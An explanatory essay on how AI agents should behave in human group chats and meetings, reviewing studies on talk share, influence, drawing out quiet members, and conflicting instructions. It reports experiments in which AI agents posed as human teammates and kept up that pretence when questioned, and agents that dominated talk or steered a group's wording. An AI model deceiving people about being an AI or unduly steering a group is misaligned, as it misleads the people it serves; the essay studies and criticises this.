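Some Slack assistants still reply only when a member of the channel mentions them. Leena AI's *Group Chat Agent for Slack* describes one that then answers either in the channel or in a private message, depending on the nature of the answer. This may protect the privacy of someone who asks about their own sick leave, but it also means that the software helps determine what the rest of the group sees.

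Enjo's *AI Agent Conversation Behavior* describes a choice between "Always" and "Only When Mentioned". The company recommends the first for support channels, where every message is meant for the AI, and the second for general channels. By default, its agent also stops responding when a second person replies in a thread, on the assumption that a human has taken over. The rule is crude, but it at least errs towards leaving people to talk to each other.

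Both are small vendors, so their settings don't show what most companies do. Larger vendors are promoting agents that need less prompting, as in Slack's *Proactive AI Agents* (2026). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), subscribers to two paid ChatGPT plans have been able to set up a task that runs whenever a new message arrives in a Slack channel since August 2026. Someone has to add ChatGPT to the channel first. Any step that needs approval waits for the subscriber, so one member can decide what the AI does with everyone else's messages.

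### Who may change the setting

Koala's panel let anyone change the agent's behaviour for the whole group. One participant who changed a setting worried afterwards about having been "very intrusive" towards a colleague, who turned out not to mind. When Houde and colleagues asked who ought to have this power, one participant compared it to an office thermostat that only a few people may touch. Another thought that anyone could make changes in a small, informal group but that a large channel should leave them to an administrator. A third proposed a majority vote on each change. Somebody else pointed out that many people in a large group don't read every message and would miss the vote.

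There is a good argument for having separate rules for making the AI quieter and making it more talkative, which all of these proposals treat as the same kind of change. If Ines lets the AI speak freely, all four people have to put up with the interruptions, but if she limits it to replying when named, the others can still ask it anything. So any member should be able to quieten it at once, without giving a reason, while making it more talkative should require the group's agreement.

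People could use this power to keep out facts they don't like. For example, Joel could silence the AI just as it was about to correct his delivery date. To make that harder, the system could show everyone that somebody has quietened the AI, and restore the old setting when the group moves to the next item. It shouldn't show who did it, because people in the Lisa experiment put up with an unwanted agent to avoid friction with a partner. The group should also agree beforehand whether an urgent warning, such as the one about the fire exit, may still get through. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it might be too fussy for a meeting of four.

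### When someone doesn't want it there

Limiting when the AI may speak doesn't help a member who objects to it listening. Lisa heard the whole discussion from the edge of the screen, and Koala's software processed every message in the channel even when Koala replied only to its name. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler, writing about ChatGPT's group chats, expected some people to dislike having an AI "just 'lurking'" in their conversations. A microphone in a room also picks up people who never joined the meeting, like the cleaner at the library.

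People can't consent or object to an AI speaking in their group unless they know it is there. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents posed as ordinary teammates in a group text chat and were prompted to keep up a human-like stance if anyone questioned their identity. Koala's messages, by contrast, carried a label that marked it as an app. An AI in a group should have a label like that, and it should answer truthfully when someone asks what it is.

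OpenAI's group chats met this condition. People had to accept an invitation, could see who was in the chat and could leave whenever they liked. But ChatGPT was part of the chat from the start, so anyone who wanted to avoid it had to miss the conversation. A group of friends can easily talk somewhere else, but if Ines left the library meeting, she would lose her say over the children's room.

The start-up Continua instead lets a user add its bot to an existing group chat by phone number, Axios reported. This spares everyone from moving to a new app, but people who joined the chat to talk to their friends may find an AI in it that they never agreed to. Axios also noted that both companies could use the conversations to train future models, after removing details that identify users. People should know that before they agree, since it affects them even if the AI never speaks.

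Before the AI joins, the group should therefore ask whether anyone objects. Some pairs found it awkward to send Lisa away, which suggests that objecting is harder once the AI has joined. It also helps if people can tell whoever called the meeting privately that they object, because a junior member may not want to be the only one to speak up.

If Ines does object, the others can leave the AI out of the room and consult it during a break. To avoid the problems of Breakout, whoever consults it should read the exact question and the full answer to everyone. An AI that hasn't heard the discussion can't warn the group about a mistake as it happens, so before Ruth announces the opening date, Marek could give it the plan and the supplier's emails and ask what the four of them have missed. The AI could then mention the fire exit.

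## How can it come to dominate a group?

Koala dominated the talk in its brainstorms at IBM, but the groups chose few of its ideas. An AI can also settle a question while saying very little, for example if it speaks once at the library meeting, to recommend opening without the children's room, and everyone goes along with it.

Dominance therefore needs three separate measures:

- **Share of talk:** how much of the speaking or writing the AI does.
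- **Share of attention:** how much of the group's listening, reading and replying goes to the AI.
- **Share of influence:** how much of what the group decides or produces comes from the AI.

### Counting the talk

Researchers often measure how unevenly a group shares its talk with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes. To calculate it, take every pair of members, find the difference between their shares, add up the differences and divide by the number of members:

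*G* = (sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all pairs) / *n*

Suppose Ruth does 50 percent of the talking, Ines 25, Joel 15 and Marek 10. The six pairs differ by 25, 35, 40, 10, 15 and 5 percentage points, which adds up to 130 points, or 1.30. Dividing by four, the number of people, gives 0.325. A value of 0 means that everyone talks equally. The value is highest when one person does all the talking. It is then 1 − 1/*n* for a group of *n* people, or 0.75 for four.

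Now suppose an AI joins and does 40 percent of the talking, and the four people do 15 percent each. Only the four pairs that include the AI differ, by 25 points each, so the coefficient is 1.00 / 5 = 0.2. The meeting looks more equal than before, although the AI talks more than two and a half times as much as anyone else. If a researcher counts only the people, the coefficient is 0, which means perfect equality. The coefficient can't show who is dominating, since it would still be 0.2 if Ruth did 40 percent of the talking and the AI did 15. It is better to report the AI's share first and then how evenly the people divide the rest.

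An AI can produce 40 percent of a group's words without taking extra turns. If it takes one turn in five, like everyone else, but its turns are three times as long as theirs, it produces 3/7 of the words, or about 43 percent.

### Equal turns, unequal words

An AI can take up more of a group's conversation by writing longer messages, even if it doesn't send more of them. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studied 179 students who ranked 15 salvaged items by their value for surviving on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. The students had 20 minutes and worked by text chat, in 37 teams of three people and 37 teams of two people and a GPT-4 agent. The agent didn't send significantly more messages than the students, but its messages were about three times as long, even though it had been told to write short, natural replies.

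*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (Choi and Nixon, 2026) appears to analyse the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It uses a Gini coefficient corrected to run from 0 to 1 for any group size. (The printed formula can't go above 0.5, but the paper reports a score of 0.64, so the formula seems to be missing a factor of two.) In a group of three, the corrected score is the largest share minus the smallest.

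| | Three people | Two people and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of turns | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Unevenness of words | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The difference in words was statistically significant, but the difference in turns was not. If the two people in a team wrote the same amount, a score of 0.64 means the AI wrote 76 percent of the words and each person 12 percent. Choi and Nixon counted the AI as a member, which is the right way to detect a talkative AI, but the score doesn't show whether the AI made the two people's shares less equal.

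Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*. They put 212 people into 92 groups of three for a similar ranking task lasting ten minutes. In 64 of the groups, one member was a supportive or contrarian GPT-5 agent posing as a person. Equality of participation, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, was 0.87 in the all-human groups, 0.89 with the supportive agent and 0.88 with the contrarian one. They concluded that the agents did not dominate.

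But the measures cover only the human participants, so the score for a group with an AI compares two people with each other and can't show whether the agent dominated. The score also isn't corrected for group size. With the correction, unevenness is about 0.19 in the all-human groups and 0.22 to 0.24 in the groups with an AI, which reverses the order, though the differences are still tiny.

The agent wrote roughly 45 percent of the words, judging by other figures in the paper, where an equal share would be 33 percent. It typically sent 10 or 11 messages totalling about 180 words, while each person sent 11 or 12 messages of nine or ten words. This is the same pattern as in the student teams but much milder, probably because the agent was restricted. Its instructions limited it to 20 words a message. About every 25 seconds, the software gave it a 50 percent chance of posting, and it could not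 post more than three messages in a row.

So the two studies don't really conflict. A talkative AI wrote most of the words, while a restricted one wrote somewhat more than its share, and people grouped with the restricted AI wrote about as much as people in groups without an AI. That last result may not hold everywhere. In the virtual-reality experiment *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the AI talked more often and for longer than its human teammates, and people on its teams communicated less than people on all-human teams.

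### Does anyone pay attention?

A long message may get little attention. Choi and colleagues found that the AI's messages drew related replies about as readily as the students' did. The AI's messages also resembled one another far more than the students' did and contained less new content. Once students had worked out which teammate was the AI, they treated it as a secretary, asking it to go over the list or remind them what was left. But they also asked it to confirm their judgements, and in many teams it planned the work while they replied with brief agreement.

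Choi and Nixon tried to measure *uptake*, which is how much others build on or endorse what somebody says. They compared the meaning of each message with that of the next four messages from other people, and subtracted the similarity expected because everyone was discussing the same task. They also counted phrases such as "good idea" soon after each message. The AI scored lower on both measures, at 0.05 against 0.11 for similarity and 0.25 against 0.84 for endorsement.

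These scores are hard to interpret. The researchers also tried them on simulated chats in which two speakers deliberately ignored the third one's ideas, and the scores barely distinguished the ignored speaker from the others. Someone who says an idea doesn't matter is still repeating it, and "yeah" often means very little. The AI also praised people often, which raised their endorsement scores, while they rarely praised it. As Choi and Nixon point out, people may have accepted the AI's contributions without discussing them, so a low score for the AI could be a sign of deference.

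People can also feel crowded out by a bot even when measures of participation don't show it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that adding a bot made no measurable difference to how evenly people took part, whether measured by number of comments or by length. Yet in the second of its two experiments, people in discussions with the bot felt they had less opportunity to participate. This was true whether the bot was labeled a moderator or a participant, and whether or not the label included "AI".

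There is also good evidence that an AI can help a group's discussion. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran nine online discussion threads with 221 students over four days. Without AI, 63 percent of participants never got a reply. With AI agents in the discussion, this fell to 27 or 21 percent, depending on the type of agent. Presumably the AI wrote many of the extra replies, so the drop doesn't mean that people paid one another more attention. The students' own contributions also became more varied, as their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. The AI seems to have given the students more to talk about, though they also had days to respond.

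### Whose words does the group end up using?

The most detailed experiment on influence is in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied how groups settle on a shared description of something that has no correct one. Every group had 24 members, some of them AI agents, and played 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each partner described it in one English sentence, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The human members earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

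The researchers varied the number of agents and measured consensus as the average similarity of everyone's final descriptions, where 1 would mean identical.

| Agents in the group of 24 | Strength of consensus | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | People |
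| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | People |

Chen and colleagues describe three patterns, depending on the number of agents. A few agents adapted to the people and helped them agree. With eight or twelve agents, neither side adapted fully and agreement weakened. With 18, the group agreed strongly again, but this time the people adapted to the agents. Typical words in the final descriptions included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. When there were many agents, people were also less satisfied with the final description, even though they had adopted it.

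To find out who had supplied the final vocabulary, the researchers took the words still in use in each of the last five rounds and checked who had used them soon after they first appeared. When agents made up 33.3 percent of the group, they scored 60.7 percent on this measure. The score is adjusted for group size, so if eight agents use "rabbit" five times and 16 people use it ten times, each side scores 50 percent. A score of 60.7 percent therefore means that agents used the eventual words about one and a half times as often per head as people did, not that they supplied three fifths of the vocabulary.

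Agents influenced the wording before they influenced the ideas. To measure influence on ideas, the researchers scored clusters of descriptions with similar meanings in the same way as they had scored words. With eight agents, the ideas score was only about 0.6 times the words score, which puts the agents' share of the ideas at around 36 percent, below an equal share of 50 percent. With 18 agents, their share of the ideas reached 100 percent.

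Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for groups of eight agents. When they told the agents to reuse their partners' phrasing, consensus didn't change significantly, and the ratio of ideas to words fell from 0.60 to 0.34. Telling the agents to stick to their own phrasing weakened consensus by 9.6 percent and raised the ratio to 1.30. The researchers take this to mean that persistent agents gain more control over the ideas but make it harder for the group to agree. That is plausible, though the ratio would also rise if the agents merely supplied fewer of the words. A smaller model that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent had less influence, and consensus recovered to 0.73.

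The main weakness is that each condition had only one group. An unusual group could have produced any row of the table, and the group with 18 agents included just six people. The task was also very different from a meeting. People exchanged written sentences in pairs about a single shape and earned money for matching each other. Nobody had to argue for a decision or deal with its consequences. The participants came from Chinese universities and wrote in English, which may have made them more likely to copy the agents' phrasing.

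The percentages shouldn't be treated as rules for meetings. One AI among four people is 20 percent of the group, but the agents in the shape game had influence partly because there were several of them and they wrote alike.

### What gives an AI its advantage

An AI's most visible advantage is the length of its messages, which clearly increases its share of the talk, but it is less clear whether length increases its influence. In the shape game, the length of a partner's description had no significant effect on how willing people were to adopt it, though each description was a single sentence. Long messages may do more harm by using up people's time, as Koala's users found.

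An AI writes quickly enough to post a complete plan while people are still typing, and the discussion then starts from that plan. In the teams that Choi and colleagues studied, the AI often proposed how to sort the items and which ones were essential. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the first contributions to an online discussion affect how people judge and respond to later ones.

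An AI also writes fluently whether or not it is right. On a dictionary-based measure of the language people use when they lead, GPT-4 scored 76 and its human teammates scored 47. It said "we" more than twice as often as they did. Readers may mistake this style for expertise, but none of these studies tested that by varying the style while keeping the content the same.

An AI doesn't get tired or need to leave, so it can keep asking for agreement until somebody gives in. One team had finished its list and was celebrating when a student wrote "fire", meaning they had done well. The AI explained that fire can't burn on the moon and went back over where they had ranked the matches and the heater. This was funny, but the same habit of reopening a finished discussion could wear down people who are trying to resist a proposal.

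In the shape game, people changed their descriptions more than the agents did, so over many rounds the group tended to drift towards whatever the agents kept writing. The agents also started out closer to one another than the people did, because they were copies of one model with the same training. If Ruth and Joel each bring an assistant built on that model, the two assistants may recommend the same opening date without consulting each other. The group may take this as confirmation, although the agreement adds little because the assistants share the same training.

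Agents may also agree with each other more readily. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that language models gave in to a majority 13.3 percent of the time when they didn't know who was in it, and 17.4 percent of the time when it was made up of fellow AIs rather than humans. The effect is small, and the experiment involved only models, so it is indirect evidence about groups that mix humans and AIs.

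### Earned and undue influence

An AI that knows more than the others arguably ought to have more influence. If it has the supplier's email, the group should accept its delivery date even if all four people remember a different one. An equal say for everyone would make the decision worse. Yan and colleagues' results support this. After the discussion, people ranked the items again on their own, and those who had worked with the contrarian agent were the most accurate, with an average error of 32.5, compared with 43.2 in the all-human groups. How evenly a group had shared the talk did not predict accuracy. (The task and its expert ranking date from the 1980s, so GPT-5 may have learned the answers in training.)

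Choi and Nixon cite the education researcher Randi Engle and her colleagues, who noticed that some students had more influence than the quality of their contributions could explain. For an AI, several comparisons would help to separate earned influence from undue influence:

- **Same content, different speaker.** If Marek read out the supplier's email, the group would accept the date just as readily. If people accept a claim only because the AI made it, its influence comes from its status.
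- **Right and wrong answers.** Suppose a group follows an AI 80 percent of the time when it is right and 70 percent when it is wrong. Most of its influence then has nothing to do with being right. If the second figure were 10 percent, people would be judging what it said.
- **Same content, different delivery.** A correct date is equally useful in eight words or eighty, and whether it comes first or fifth. If a longer or earlier version wins more support, the extra influence is undue.
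- **Facts and preferences.** Knowing when the shelving will arrive gives the AI no special authority on whether children should have to wait for their room.

By these standards, the agents' extra influence in the shape game was mostly unearned. The figure had no correct description, so the agents can't have won people over by knowing more. The moon and winter tasks have expert answers, but neither study compared how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. A designer could easily test this by planting some errors in the AI's answers.

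### Limits a group could set

Some of these limits have evidence behind them, but most are proposals.

| Limit | A workable rule | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | 20 words, unless someone asks for more | Yan and colleagues used this together with limits on timing, so its separate effect is unknown |
| Share of talk | Over any ten minutes, no more words than an equal share | None of these studies tested a limit on words |
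| Proposing an answer | Wait until everyone who wants to has proposed one | Untested in these studies |
| Choice of words | Use the terms the group already uses | Chen and colleagues' accommodating agents had less influence on ideas relative to words, with no significant loss of consensus |
| Several agents | Agents built on the same model share one allowance | Untested |

Software should enforce the first two limits, because Choi and colleagues' agent exceeded its length limit when that limit was only an instruction. The AI's share should be measured in words, since it can take an equal number of turns and still write most of the text. If each of the four people at the library says 100 words in ten minutes, the AI may say up to 100, or five short remarks, but it should usually say much less. Answers that someone has asked for and urgent warnings, like the one about the fire exit, shouldn't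 count.

The rule about going first should cover recommendations but not facts. If the AI withholds the delivery date until everyone has suggested an opening day, they will all have to start again. But when Ruth asks which day they should open, the AI can let the others answer first. It could also write down its recommendation before the discussion and reveal it afterwards, which would keep it from setting the starting point or just repeating what the others have said. Anyone without a suggestion should be able to pass, or one silent member could keep the AI waiting indefinitely.

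When such agents share an allowance, they count as a single party in Schegloff's sense. If Ruth's and Joel's assistants run on the same model and reach the same conclusion from the same emails, one of them should say it once. If they disagree, both should speak, because the group needs to know that the emails are inconclusive.

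## Whom should it address, and should it draw out quieter members?

An AI can have a large influence on who else speaks, even if it says very little. If it asks the library meeting, "Joel, has the supplier confirmed the lorry?", it selects Joel to speak next and passes over Ruth, Ines and Marek. A chair does this throughout a meeting, but a group usually knows who its chair is and has accepted them in that role. An AI that calls on people by name takes over part of the chair's job, so it should have a reason each time.

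### Choosing an addressee

| The AI speaks to | When this fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | Nobody else needs the answer | The two of them carry on and the others drop out |
| Everyone | The message affects what the group is deciding, or anyone might know the answer | The quickest speaker takes the turn |
| One named member | That person probably knows, or has just lost a turn | They have to respond in front of everyone |
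| One member in private | The message is about that person and not about the decision | Nobody else can check it |

Replying to the asker can leave other people out, because the next person to speak in a group tends to be whoever spoke just before the current speaker. If Ruth asks for the delivery date and the AI ends its answer with "Shall I check the storage costs too?", the turn goes back to Ruth. If it says only "The 21st", anyone can speak next.

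The AI can privately remind Joel that he promised to bring an invoice. It should tell the whole group the delivery date, because the others need it too, and the people who consulted Lisa in private rooms reported back selectively.

### Prompting in public or in private

Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, ran an early controlled test of ways to draw in a quiet member. They put 185 strangers into 42 text chats of three to six people and gave each group 30 minutes to write a slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, a bot picked out whoever had contributed least and sent a prompt. They tested five ways of sending it, plus a control version in which the bot only made a general remark about balanced participation, with seven groups for each version. The table gives unevenness as a Gini coefficient, so lower is more even.

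| Who got the prompt | Unevenness of participation | Embarrassment (1 to 7) | Most common complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quiet member, in public | 0.19 | 3.91 | Embarrassing |
| The quiet member, in private | 0.11 | 3.38 | Easy to ignore |
| Everyone, in public | 0.10 | 3.58 | Unclear who was meant |
| Everyone, marked as private | 0.13 | 3.23 | Easy to ignore |
| A talkative peer, asked to involve the quiet member | Not significantly different from the first row | 2.93 | Awkward |
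| General remark only | 0.15 | 4.12 | |

A private note to the quiet member and a public message to everyone both led to significantly more even participation than singling the person out in public, and both did better than the general remark. Private messages were also significantly less embarrassing than public ones. But each version had only seven groups, so one or two lopsided chats could account for much of the difference, and scores varied far more among the groups where the quiet member was singled out in public.

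The wording matters too. The bot told people in front of strangers that they "have written relatively fewer messages", which is unkind. The experiment is good evidence against publicly telling people that they have written less than others, but much weaker evidence against inviting them to speak with a question like "Marek, what do you think?"

Prompting through a peer had the lowest embarrassment score. The bot privately asked the most talkative member to bring the quiet one in. Many of those asked rewrote its stock message to sound more natural, for example by asking which slogan the person liked so far, while others were busy with the task and ignored the request. Afterwards, people in these groups said they were slightly more willing to involve a quiet colleague, while people in groups where the bot singled someone out publicly said they were less willing. The difference was not statistically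 significant, but it would make sense if people stop looking after one another once a bot does it for them.

None of this improved the slogans. The groups that got only the general remark had the highest average rating, 3.57 out of 5 against about 3 for the rest, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Whether the group decides better

Psychologists use *hidden profile* tasks to test whether drawing people out helps. Each member gets only some of the facts, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them, so one silent member can keep the group from finding it. Writing a slogan is a poor test because it doesn't depend on what any one person knows.

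In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues gave such a task to 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three cities to host a sporting event, and each member's own facts favoured the wrong city. Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator, which had no information about the cities and posted to the whole group every 90 seconds. These groups mentioned, on average, 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. In 61 percent of them, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39 percent of groups with no help and 47 percent of groups with an untrained human facilitator.

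The AI probably achieved this partly by naming people. On average, 68 percent of its messages in a discussion addressed a particular member, compared with 25 percent of the human facilitators' messages. Participants disagreed about whether they liked it. One said it "reminded me to start sharing more", and another felt pressured, "like it singled me out".

But the groups with the AI chose the best city only 23 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for groups without help, a difference that could be chance. Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen by adding up the pros and cons it had mentioned. The best city would have won in 63 percent of the groups with the AI and 60 percent of those without, so the extra facts hardly changed which city came out ahead. Many groups had enough information to choose correctly but didn't use it. They gave much more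 weight to facts about the city they had favoured from the start.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had better results with 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. Their facilitator also lacked the facts about the candidates. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon, but only when another model judged that one of these would help. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private version. With each setup, 26 of 46 groups chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 without a facilitator.

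The amount each person wrote was about as unequal with the AI as without it, so more equal talk can't explain the improvement. The scoring may explain part of it. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with either version of the AI were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some groups may have scored better only because the last doubter changed their vote. The experiment also can't show which of the three kinds of message helped.

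Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that each member received different messages. Do and colleagues found private messages less embarrassing, but those messages were about a person's own silence, whereas Córdova and colleagues' private facilitators also sent summaries and counterarguments about the candidates. People may want to hear about their own behaviour privately and about the decision with the whole group. Neither study tested that distinction, but it fits both results, and dividing messages this way would be a sensible default.

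Negotiation is harder because the members want different things. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators in negotiations, but language models played all the negotiators, so the evidence is indirect. Among competitive negotiators, agreement rose by 10.65 percent with a mediator designed to be socially intelligent and by 7.01 percent with a generic one. In a real meeting, unlike in the simulation, people can feel singled out and the mediator would not always get a turn when it tried to speak.

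### Asking talkative members to make room

People often stay quiet because someone else dominates the conversation. In *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024) tried to change that with a 28-centimetre robot. Ten experienced doctors each discussed medical AI with two students or junior doctors. In one condition, the robot ignored the senior doctor, turned towards whichever junior was speaking, and once a minute asked the quieter junior, "What do you think?" In another, it treated all three people alike, and in a third, it stayed still.

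The title claims more than the experiment showed. The senior doctors' speaking time differed across the three conditions overall (p = .026), but no two conditions differed significantly. The seniors' satisfaction didn't change measurably either, though with ten groups that is only weak evidence of no effect. When the robot stayed still, the juniors were less satisfied in discussions where the talk was more equal. Komura and colleagues suggest that speaking up without help was stressful. This is a single correlation across ten groups, but it is a reason for designers not to assume that juniors want equal time.

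A system can also speak to members between meetings. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that privately collected feedback after one meeting and passed it on, without names, before the next. The agent then asked each person to set a goal, such as leaving room for others, and to recall a time when they had failed to meet it. Psychologists call this the *induced hypocrisy procedure*. Noticing the gap between a value and one's own conduct is uncomfortable enough to prompt a change.

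In a laboratory study of 28 people in seven groups, participants rated the meeting with the intervention better on four of five measures. That meeting always came second, so practice may explain some of the better ratings. The paper's abstract reports that speaking times became more balanced, but neither statistical test of this was significant (p = .11 and .15). In a field study at a consulting firm, only four of ten people gave the agent any feedback to pass on, and three of those gave only praise. Some senior staff thought their colleagues should learn to give feedback in person.

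### Speaking on someone's behalf

Some people won't raise a point no matter how kindly they're asked. *Can You Say This for Me?* tested its shared proxy with 16 students in four groups. They all wore mixed-reality headsets that showed the proxy, an animated character called Bob, sitting at their table. A student could privately choose a type of remark, a topic and one of three suggested points. Bob then waited for a short pause, raised his hand and made the point without saying who had chosen it. Each group also did a similar task with an anonymous text board instead of Bob.

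Eight students said they had used Bob, the proxy, for something they hadn't said aloud, and three said the same of the board, but the difference wasn't quite significant (p = .0625). Bob spoke 13 times. The group followed up his point within 20 seconds four times, and three of these follow-ups led to longer exchanges. The researchers saw nothing similar after the six posts on the board. However, eight of Bob's 13 turns came from students in the more talkative half of their group, so he didn't mainly speak for quieter students.

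It also had drawbacks. Bob sometimes spoke after the group had moved on. He once turned a student's point into a larger claim, and the student had no way to retract it publicly. One participant worried that someone else could take credit for a good idea, and another felt hurt when the others dismissed what Bob said. A proxy can also make one person's repeated objection look like the view of several people.

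The students knew that Bob's points came from one of them. An AI that also speaks for itself would need to say each time that it is passing on someone else's point, for example "Someone has asked me to bring up the cost of storage." Otherwise the library group might take Marek's worry for the AI's own analysis and give it more weight, or less, than if Marek had raised it himself. The AI should also warn Marek that the others may guess the point is his, since there are only four people at the table.

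### Is equal talk a good aim?

Most of these systems rest on the assumption that a quiet member should say more. Komura and colleagues, like many others in the field, cite a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues, who found that groups performed better when their members took turns more evenly. That finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that getting a group to take turns more evenly would improve its performance. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQ accounted for most of the difference in performance between groups. They found no support for a benefit from even turn-taking.

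The experiments with AI also don't support the assumption that more even participation improves a group's results. Do and colleagues' bot made participation more even but didn't improve the slogans. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator led to better decisions without evening out who talked. The results of Yan and colleagues' ranking task didn't support the assumption either.

People do seem to enjoy balanced conversations slightly more. Zhang, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Time is On My Side*, analysed 1,594 video chats between pairs of strangers, who rated their enjoyment on a scale with a maximum of 9. The most balanced quarter averaged 7.53 and the least balanced quarter 7.25. How the pairs reached a balance made more difference. Those who took turns at talking for long stretches averaged 7.79, while those who went quickly back and forth averaged 7.26, about the same as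 pairs in which one person dominated throughout. An AI that tried to even out every minute of talk would break up the kind of conversation that people liked best. (These were pairs with no decision to make, so the numbers may not carry over to a meeting.)

In comments on the lopsided chats, some of the quieter partners said they had enjoyed listening to a good storyteller, while others said they couldn't get a word in. Their share of the talk looks the same in both cases. Marek, too, may be silent because he agrees, because Joel knows more about shelving, because he is nervous about contradicting Ruth, or because he would rather listen today. Pushing him to speak would help only if he is nervous, and even then it might make him more nervous.

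A better aim is inclusion, which Houtti and colleagues take to mean that people can take part how and as much as they choose, without others getting in their way. By this standard, someone who says nothing for an hour may be fully included. They also warn that their own method could pressure thoughtful listeners to behave like talkers if talkers decide what counts as good participation.

The exception is when a quiet member knows something the group needs. The AI usually can't tell who that is, but it can ask everyone once, before a decision, whether they know something that hasn't come up. It should name a person only if it has a reason to think they know. Marek was the one asking about a tracking number, so the AI can fairly ask, "Marek, did you find out where the lorry is?" It shouldn't say, "Marek, we haven't heard from you," because that tells him only that someone has been tracking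 how much he speaks.

### A colleague who has twice lost the floor

Suppose Marek is the most junior of the four. He began to say something about the lorry and gave way to Ines. A few minutes later he says "The thing is–" just as Ruth starts talking, and he stops again. The AI could respond in three ways.

The AI could ask an open question, such as "Does anyone want to add anything about the lorry?" This embarrasses nobody, but it gives the turn to whoever starts first, and twice just now someone else has started before Marek.

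The AI could send him a private note: "You started to say something about the lorry. Would you like me to ask the others to wait?" He can say no without the others knowing. But he has to notice the note and answer it while following the discussion, which may have moved on by then. A note that only encouraged him to speak up would be worse, because he would have to break in a third time.

Or it could say aloud, "Marek, were you going to say something about the lorry?" This gives him the turn. It is probably the best choice here, because Marek has already shown that he wants to speak, so the AI doesn't have to guess what his silence means. The question doesn't mention how little he has said, and he can easily reply, "No, it's fine." The AI should ask at the next point where the speaker might be finished, before the subject changes. If he declines, it should leave him alone.

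No experiment has compared these three options for someone who keeps losing the floor. The public question is risky. Marek may have stopped because he realised he was about to contradict his boss, and the AI can't tell that from a half-finished phrase. If the group is tense, or Ruth has already reacted badly to disagreement, the private note is safer despite the delay.

In a group chat, six other messages can bury Marek's question within a minute. The AI can then quote it and add, "Marek's question about the tracking number is still open." This brings the question back to everyone's attention without asking Marek to say anything more.

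## Whom does it answer to when members want different things?

Members may also give the AI conflicting instructions. Suppose Ruth manages the library, the AI is keeping the agenda, and Tom from the building firm has joined the meeting as a guest. Ruth asks the AI to end the discussion and write up the decision. Ines asks it to keep the discussion open, because nobody has settled what happens to the children's room. Then Tom asks it for the library's budget, which shows how much money is left for extra building work.

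The AI has to know which of them are its *principals*, the people whose instructions it should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. (Obeying someone is different from agreeing with them. The AI can end the meeting at Ruth's request without taking her side about the children's room.)

### Rules written with one user in mind

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by where they come from:

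1. **Root:** fixed rules that nobody can override.
2. **System:** other rules set by OpenAI.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever built the application.
4. **User:** requests from the people using it.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that the context can override, such as not swearing.

Quoted text and tool output have no authority. Higher levels override lower ones, and when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one applies.

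With one user, that last rule makes sense because people change their minds. But Ruth, Ines and Tom are all users, and they share the message format's only "user" role. Applied literally, the rule would have the AI close the discussion for Ruth, reopen it for Ines and close it again if Ruth repeated herself, so it would always follow the last speaker. The AI might also send Tom the budget, since nobody has told it not to. OpenAI doesn't endorse these outcomes. They are an inference from applying the rule to several people, whereas OpenAI explains it with a single user who asks a follow-up question or changes the subject.

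A developer can prevent the problem with an instruction such as "Only Ruth can end the meeting, and guests don't get documents", which outranks anything the members say. The group should be able to read that instruction, because users often can't see what a developer has written. Without such an instruction, the model has little basis for deciding whom to follow. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models through interfaces that had no separate roles for different users, so everyone's words had to go into one user message with names attached.

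OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. The company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it has an updated chain of command and a new subsection on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

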